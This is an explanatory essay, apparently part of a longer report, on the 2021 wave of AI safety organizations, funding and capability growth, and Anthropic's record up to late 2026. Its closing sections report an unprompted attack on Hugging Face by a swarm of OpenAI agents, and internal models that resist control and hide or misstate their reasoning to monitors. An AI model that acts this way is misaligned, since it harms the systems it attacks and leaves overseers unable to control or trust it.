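The rival explanation with the most survey evidence is that effective altruism had been recruiting for years and its recruits were now old enough to start and staff organizations. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of them working on or interested in problems that affect the long-term future. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20. Most of the influences they described probably dated from 2015 to 2018.

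Many of these people were still in training. According to Open Philanthropy, 39 percent had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 68 percent had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Someone who discovered these ideas at 20 in 2015, finished a degree two years later and then spent five years on a doctorate would be looking for a research job in 2022. Recruits like these could have produced a wave of new organizations around 2021 even without GPT-3.

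Issa Rice's AI Watch database fits this account. The number of recorded positions that began each year more than tripled, from 245 in 2014 to 809 in 2018, and then levelled off. The database is only a rough guide, but the big increase it records came before GPT-3.

The growing pool of recruits better explains why organizations could hire than why so many began in one year, because the pool grew gradually. Money and training also don't always lead to safety research. Open Philanthropy had been paying for doctoral students in AI since 2018, but judging by the abstracts on their websites, more than half of the first two classes published nothing relevant to safety between 2019 and 2021.

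None of these surveys can test GPT-3's effect directly. Rose warns that the Open Philanthropy survey includes few people who had entered the field very recently and consists mostly of success stories. The survey also took place a few months after GPT-3, so it would not include anyone who changed careers because of the model in 2021.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* covered the effective altruism movement as a whole. Among people who got involved in 2020, 17 percent had first heard of the movement from someone they knew, 16.5 percent from 80,000 Hours and 15 percent from a podcast. These figures don't measure GPT-3's influence, because someone could hear about effective altruism from a friend and then choose to focus on AI because of GPT-3.

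Interviews with safety researchers would be more direct evidence. *How to become an AI safety researcher* draws on conversations with eleven of them, but they were not a random sample and did not include people who tried to enter the field and gave up. A comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* describes a survey that asked 70 people about arguments for AI risk, or "what converted you". That is close to the question here, but the organizers offered to share the results only privately.

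### A judgement on each case

The table grades GPT-3's effect on each claim. "Strong" means the outcome would probably have been different without GPT-3, "moderate" means it might well have been different, and "weak" means it would probably have been much the same. For budgets, "existence" means the increase in giving.

| Case | Strongest evidence for GPT-3 | Strongest rival cause | Existence | Timing | Direction |
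|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its founders could point investors to the model they had just built | Conflict at OpenAI | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| ARC | GPT-3 helped the Anthropic group to leave, which gave Christiano less reason to stay | His older plan to return to theory | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Redwood | It chose to experiment on language models and used an imitation of GPT-3 | The end of MIRI's main program | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
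| Conjecture | Most of its early staff came from a group that formed to copy GPT-3 | GPT-2, which Leahy had already tried to copy | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Philanthropic budgets | Open Philanthropy asked for research on deep learning in 2021 | Donors' new wealth, and more groups to fund | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

GPT-3's influence on the direction of Anthropic's research is rated low because the main subjects of that research were older than GPT-3. Amodei had worked on RLHF since 2017, Olah was already studying the insides of neural networks, and the group believed in scaling by 2019.

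GPT-3's influence on Redwood is harder to judge. Redwood's early experiments used models not much larger than GPT-2, so it could have done similar research without GPT-3. But researchers choose subjects partly by what they think will matter, and by 2021 it was much easier to believe that language models would matter.

MIRI's failure mattered too, because most of its engineers left afterwards and were looking for something new, but it does not explain why Redwood chose its subject.

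### The case for a common cause

The best argument for GPT-3 as a common cause starts with the number of new groups. McAleese lists 11 for the 2010s, or about one a year, and nine in 2021 alone. If groups formed independently at the old average rate, the chance of nine or more in a year would be less than one in 100,000. Even at five a year, the decade's peak, reached in 2016, the chance would be about 7 percent. Separate explanations for each group, such as a quarrel or a failed program, make the cluster look like a remarkable coincidence, whereas GPT-3 could explain it because it was news to all the founders at once.

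GPT-3 also contributed to some of the other apparent causes of the wave. EleutherAI formed to replicate GPT-3, then supplied Redwood with a model and Conjecture with most of its staff. GPT-3's success also made control of OpenAI's language models more valuable, which gave the company's leaders more to fight about. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for months when Amodei wrote his memo criticizing it as a "market" company.

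The weak point is the assumption that groups form independently. The same few people, such as Holden Karnofsky and Christiano, appear in several of these stories. In such a field, one departure can set off others, so new groups would tend to form in clusters even without an outside shock. By one measure in the Open Philanthropy survey, direct contact with particular people received about 30 percent of the credit for respondents' largest influences.

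Some groups that started or became independent in 2021 had little to do with language models. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group, separated from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its director wanted to take a job at DeepMind, and the group wanted more independence. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum and offices for researchers, started the same year, as did Nonlinear, which planned to help people in the field hire personal assistants. If GPT-3 had been the main cause of the wave, new groups should have been concentrated in language model research. The growth in support services fits better with an increase in money and people, although GPT-3 might have made donors and founders across the field feel more urgency.

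### The case for one condition among several

The opposite view is that GPT-3 was one helpful condition in a field that was ready to grow. OpenAI's leaders had fallen out, MIRI's staff needed new work, a generation of recruits was finishing training, and donors had more money than good projects. Any of these could have led to a new organization. The number of jobs on 80,000 Hours' AI safety board rose from 80 at the end of 2020 to 128 a year later, so employers were expanding quickly, and existing groups must account for some of that growth.

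This account also has a timing problem. Dustin Moskovitz could easily have paid for many more safety researchers in 2019, and recruits had been arriving for years. Because funding and recruits built up slowly, they don't explain by themselves why the new organizations were founded when they were. The conflict at OpenAI explains the timing of Anthropic's founding and partly explains ARC's, but it doesn't explain Conjecture's.

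A cause can be important even when it is only one of several conditions. If Anthropic needed both a quarrel and a famous model to raise $124 million, it makes little sense to divide the credit between them by percentage. The case against GPT-3 as the main cause is persuasive for ARC, Redwood and donors' budgets. It is less persuasive for Anthropic, because unhappy researchers who had not worked on GPT-3 might have found other jobs instead of founding a company.

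### Two ways to imagine 2021 without GPT-3

If OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 in 2020, another company would probably have built something similar within a couple of years, though perhaps not much sooner, since Google announced PaLM only in April 2022. Amodei would still have been at odds with Greg Brockman and Altman, and would probably have left. He would have had more trouble raising money, so he might have started a smaller laboratory or joined an existing one. Christiano would probably have founded ARC by 2022. Shlegeris would still have needed new work after leaving MIRI, and Open Philanthropy would still have had money to fund him. EleutherAI would have had no GPT-3 to copy, so Conjecture would probably not exist.

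Suppose instead that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 and its loss had levelled off well above the forecast. This would have been much worse for Anthropic. Amodei had pushed for the project, and his group could hardly have asked investors for hundreds of millions of dollars to continue in the same direction. Christiano could have founded ARC anyway, because his case for prosaic alignment did not depend on GPT-3's success. Open Philanthropy would have had less reason to ask for research on large models, but it had been worried about AI since 2016 and would probably have found something else to fund.

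## Did safety work keep pace with AI capability?

AI developers were also growing while the new safety organizations were being founded. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of technical safety researchers roughly doubled and donations to AI safety almost tripled, while the compute used to train the largest known model rose almost ninefold.

| Measure | 2020 | 2022 | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
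| Technical safety researchers | 62 to 183 | 100 to 300 | 1.6 to 2.2 times |
| Donations for AI safety, including policy | About $40M | About $110M | 2.8 times |
| Private investment in AI | $61.6B | $91.9B | 1.5 times |
| Cost of training the largest models | | | About 5.8 times |
| Compute for the largest known model, in operations | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8.7 times |
| Teams that had trained a language model with at least 10<sup>23</sup> operations | 2 | 12 | 6 times |

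The 2020 figure for donations is 80,000 Hours' yearly average for 2017 to 2019, because there is no better one. The 2022 figure is the sum of $72 million from Open Philanthropy, $32 million from the FTX Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's average yearly donations.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) shows that private investment in AI doubled in 2021 and then fell by 27 percent in 2022. For every $100 that investors put into AI companies, donors gave about 6 cents to AI safety in 2020 and 12 cents in 2022. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that safety funding was catching up, because much of the investment had nothing to do with powerful AI. For example, the largest deal of 2022 was in a Chinese maker of electric cars.

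Training cost is a better comparison. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, or 5.8 over two years. Compute grew faster than cost because chips improved.

The number of teams comes mostly from Epoch AI's list of notable models. In 2020 only Google and OpenAI had trained language models on this scale. AI21 Labs, Naver, Inspur, DeepMind, Baidu, and a joint Microsoft and Nvidia team joined them in 2021, and Meta, Amazon, Tsinghua University, and the BigScience project did so in 2022. The list has no compute estimate for Anthropic's first models, so the 12 teams do not include Anthropic.

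Counts of the models themselves are less consistent. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, counted 21 models released in 2022 that used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. For 2020, the main text gives two and the summary gives 11. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), a later version of the same data, lists five by 2020 and 32 by 2022. As with safety groups, later searches found older examples that earlier ones had missed.

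Models had also become larger than public information showed. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, so at the end of 2022 most safety researchers had never seen the most powerful model in existence.

These growth rates don't measure how much safety work was needed. A model's loss falls slowly as compute grows, and one good safety method can work on many models. But if the field had too few researchers in 2020, doubling their number probably didn't fix that, because developers scaled much faster.

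### How much of Anthropic counts as safety?

The donation figures leave out Anthropic, which raised $580 million in 2022, more than five times what donors gave to AI safety that year. Including it can reverse the result. The calculation is:

Growth = ($110 million + share of Anthropic that counts × Anthropic's money) / $40 million

There seems to be no public figure for what Anthropic spent in 2022. The $150 million in the table is an assumption. It would be a lot for a company with around 40 staff that spring, but not for one buying compute for large experiments. The table also shows the result of counting all the money Anthropic raised that year, which is how a list of grants by award date would count it. The middle row uses 42 percent because that was the share of Anthropic's staff who worked on alignment in 2021.

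| Share of Anthropic that counts | Growth, if it spent $150 million | Growth, counting the $580 million it raised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 42 percent | 4.3 times | 8.8 times |
| All | 6.5 times | 17 times |

If Anthropic spent $150 million, at least 80 percent of it would have to count as safety work for safety spending to have kept up with the cost of training. Counting all the money Anthropic raised would make safety spending look much higher, but the company could not have spent it all by December.

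If all of Anthropic's budget counts as safety spending, OpenAI's spending on GPT-3 should count too. The argument for including Anthropic's large models is that safety researchers needed them for experiments, and the same people gave that reason for building GPT-3. Andy Jones put the cost of GPT-3 at about $15 million, including staff. Adding that to the 2020 total reduces the growth in safety spending from 6.5 times to 4.7 times, which is below the growth in training costs.

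Counting part of Anthropic's budget as safety spending seems most reasonable. Its interpretability research would have been safety work anywhere, but its large models were also the basis of a future product. Counted this way, safety spending grew quickly but still fell behind. The choice affects headcounts much less, because even all 40 of Anthropic's staff would have been a small part of a field of 300.

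### The charge that safety researchers sped up AI

All these calculations assume that Anthropic's spending on large models did not harm safety. Some critics within the AI safety community think it did a great deal of harm, and that Anthropic's founders had been doing harm since their time at OpenAI.

Four of Anthropic's seven founders helped write the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Dario Amodei then pushed for a very large GPT-3, although some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. OpenAI published both results, and competitors learned from them what to build and roughly how well it would work. Critics argue that people who wanted more time for safety research would have kept the results private. Amodei and Paul Christiano had also helped develop RLHF, which made language models much easier to sell.

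Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* supports part of this account. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo on the benefits of larger language models. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to spend more on them. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, urged colleagues to combine their compute and train one giant model, and researchers at Meta asked for more resources. Hao writes that executives at Google and Meta did not commit to this approach until ChatGPT alarmed them. The critics conclude that no other company was ready to scale so fast, and that without Amodei's group a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

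Anthropic's founding then added a competitor. One person who left with Amodei told Hao that they were "on a clock", because each generation of models would cost more to match than the last. The critics see a pattern in this. OpenAI's founders had distrusted DeepMind's leaders, just as Anthropic's founders later distrusted OpenAI's. Each new company attracted researchers and money by promising to be more careful, then needed far more money from investors who wanted a return.

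### The reply

Anthropic's founders say that safety research needs frontier models and that a careful company can set standards others copy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he tries to encourage this copying. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done this. His evidence is his own experience, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers.

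He also acknowledges a problem with the strategy. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Christiano has defended early scaling on different grounds. He argues that if developers had held back, chips would have kept improving, and someone could later have made a much bigger jump. Jones had called this situation an overhang. Christiano guesses that avoiding it did more good than the extra safety work people would have done if AI had progressed more slowly. Critics answer that AI companies' demand for chips leads manufacturers to make more of them, so scaling early also makes larger models possible later.

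Amodei also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. If he is right, an extra year is more useful now than it was then, so moving fast early on did less harm than it seems to have. But his argument also implies that safety experiments on the still weaker models of 2021 and 2022 were less valuable, and the chance to do such experiments was one of the reasons for building large models.

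### What happened to the pace of AI

Other developers learned from GPT-3. Meta's OPT-175B and BigScience's BLOOM-176B, both from 2022, copied its size almost exactly. Six new teams reached its scale of compute in 2021.

However, the overall growth of compute did not suddenly accelerate. Epoch AI found that the largest language models grew fastest before the middle of 2020, while they were catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. After that they grew about five times a year, close to the general trend for frontier models. Growth of four to five times a year from GPT-3's compute would give between 1 and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations by March 2023, a range that includes GPT-4's compute. GPT-3 may still have affected the trend, because growth might have slowed if OpenAI had not shown that scaling worked.

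The charge is therefore stronger against the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which did much of the catching up, than against Anthropic's first two years. Anthropic sold nothing before ChatGPT. The critics probably also exaggerate how long other companies would have waited, since Google announced PaLM, a much larger model than GPT-3, more than six months before ChatGPT.

### The model Anthropic held back

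Anthropic's best evidence of restraint is its decision not to release the first version of Claude, its language model, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research instead. *Core Views on AI Safety*, its March 2023 strategy statement, describes this decision. By then Anthropic had begun to release Claude, and the statement explains that other public models had become nearly as good.

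By holding Claude back, Anthropic gave up the chance to release a capable chatbot before OpenAI did. The decision delayed the rush into chatbots by about half a year at most, because Anthropic could not control when OpenAI released its own.

Anthropic soon began to compete on capability. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that the company had told investors it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day and expected to need $1 billion over 18 months. Later that year Claude could take in 100,000 tokens at a time, about three times as many as ChatGPT. Many programmers preferred the version that came out in March 2024, and that October Anthropic released an early agent that could operate a computer.

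Some supporters felt misled because they had understood that Anthropic would stay slightly behind its rivals' public models. Anthropic did not promise this in its 2023 statement, but it did say that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with what the company did next.

The record on standards is also mixed. In September 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable. OpenAI and DeepMind later published their own policies. This is the best example of the copying that Amodei describes, although the British government had also asked leading companies for such policies before its AI summit that November.

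Anthropic's original policy committed it to define the fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. It later revised the policy, and in May 2025 it released a model under the third level without having publicly defined the fourth. When a company that leads on standards relaxes its own, others may follow.

### What existed when ChatGPT arrived

The new groups had been working for less than two years when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they had not had time to produce much. They probably contributed least to RLHF, the method behind ChatGPT, since OpenAI was already using it and would have made ChatGPT without them.

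Evaluation is a clearer case of safety work keeping pace. Beth Barnes's team at ARC was ready to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The team had spent months working out how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI probably could not have found other outside testers who had done the same. By then, Anthropic had also completed its first trial of sandwiching, Cotra's test of human supervision.

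Interpretability research made progress, but nobody could use the tools it produced to check whether ChatGPT was telling the truth. Anthropic had found induction heads, and Redwood had developed causal scrubbing. Chris Olah would probably have continued some of this work at OpenAI, so only part of it depended on the new groups.

The new groups' most lasting contribution may have been a supply of experienced safety researchers. They employed dozens of people who had worked with language models, and Redwood's bootcamp and MATS had trained more. Universities could not easily have done the same, because most had no large models to work on. Stanford HAI counted 32 significant machine learning models from industry in 2022 and three from academia. EleutherAI helped by releasing models that anyone could examine. Some safety researchers were therefore already available when ChatGPT made AI a public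 issue and companies and governments wanted to hire them.

### Anthropic in late 2026

Anthropic now sells some of the strongest public models in the world and has listed its shares. Amodei, its chief executive, also wants the whole industry to slow down. In September he gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over computers across the internet. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

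In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside each frontier company. It would also limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI, and slow frontier development as a whole. The proposal differs sharply from Anthropic's position in 2024, when it opposed the original version of a California safety bill partly because the state could have penalized companies before they caused any harm. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

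In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei is calling for restraint while his company is winning the race and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but thinks this is a reason not to let AI companies regulate themselves. Amodei's November proposals partly answer this objection, since they would give governments real power over Anthropic too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains instead that Amodei asserts AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it.

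Slowing down now fits Amodei's view that time is most useful once models are capable enough to learn from. Anthropic would also have more to lose by slowing down than it did in 2022, when it had no customers. The measures it has taken alone so far have mostly required smaller sacrifices, such as giving METR's evaluators access to its offices and systems. A spokesperson also said the company had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

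*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to the report, the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees fear that executives will put profits first.

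One proposal is to keep such models inside the companies, as Anthropic did with the first Claude. In 2022 this made sense because releasing the model might have started a race. But it offers much less protection against a model its developers cannot control, particularly one they are using to build the next. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Some insiders think researchers can solve the control problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.
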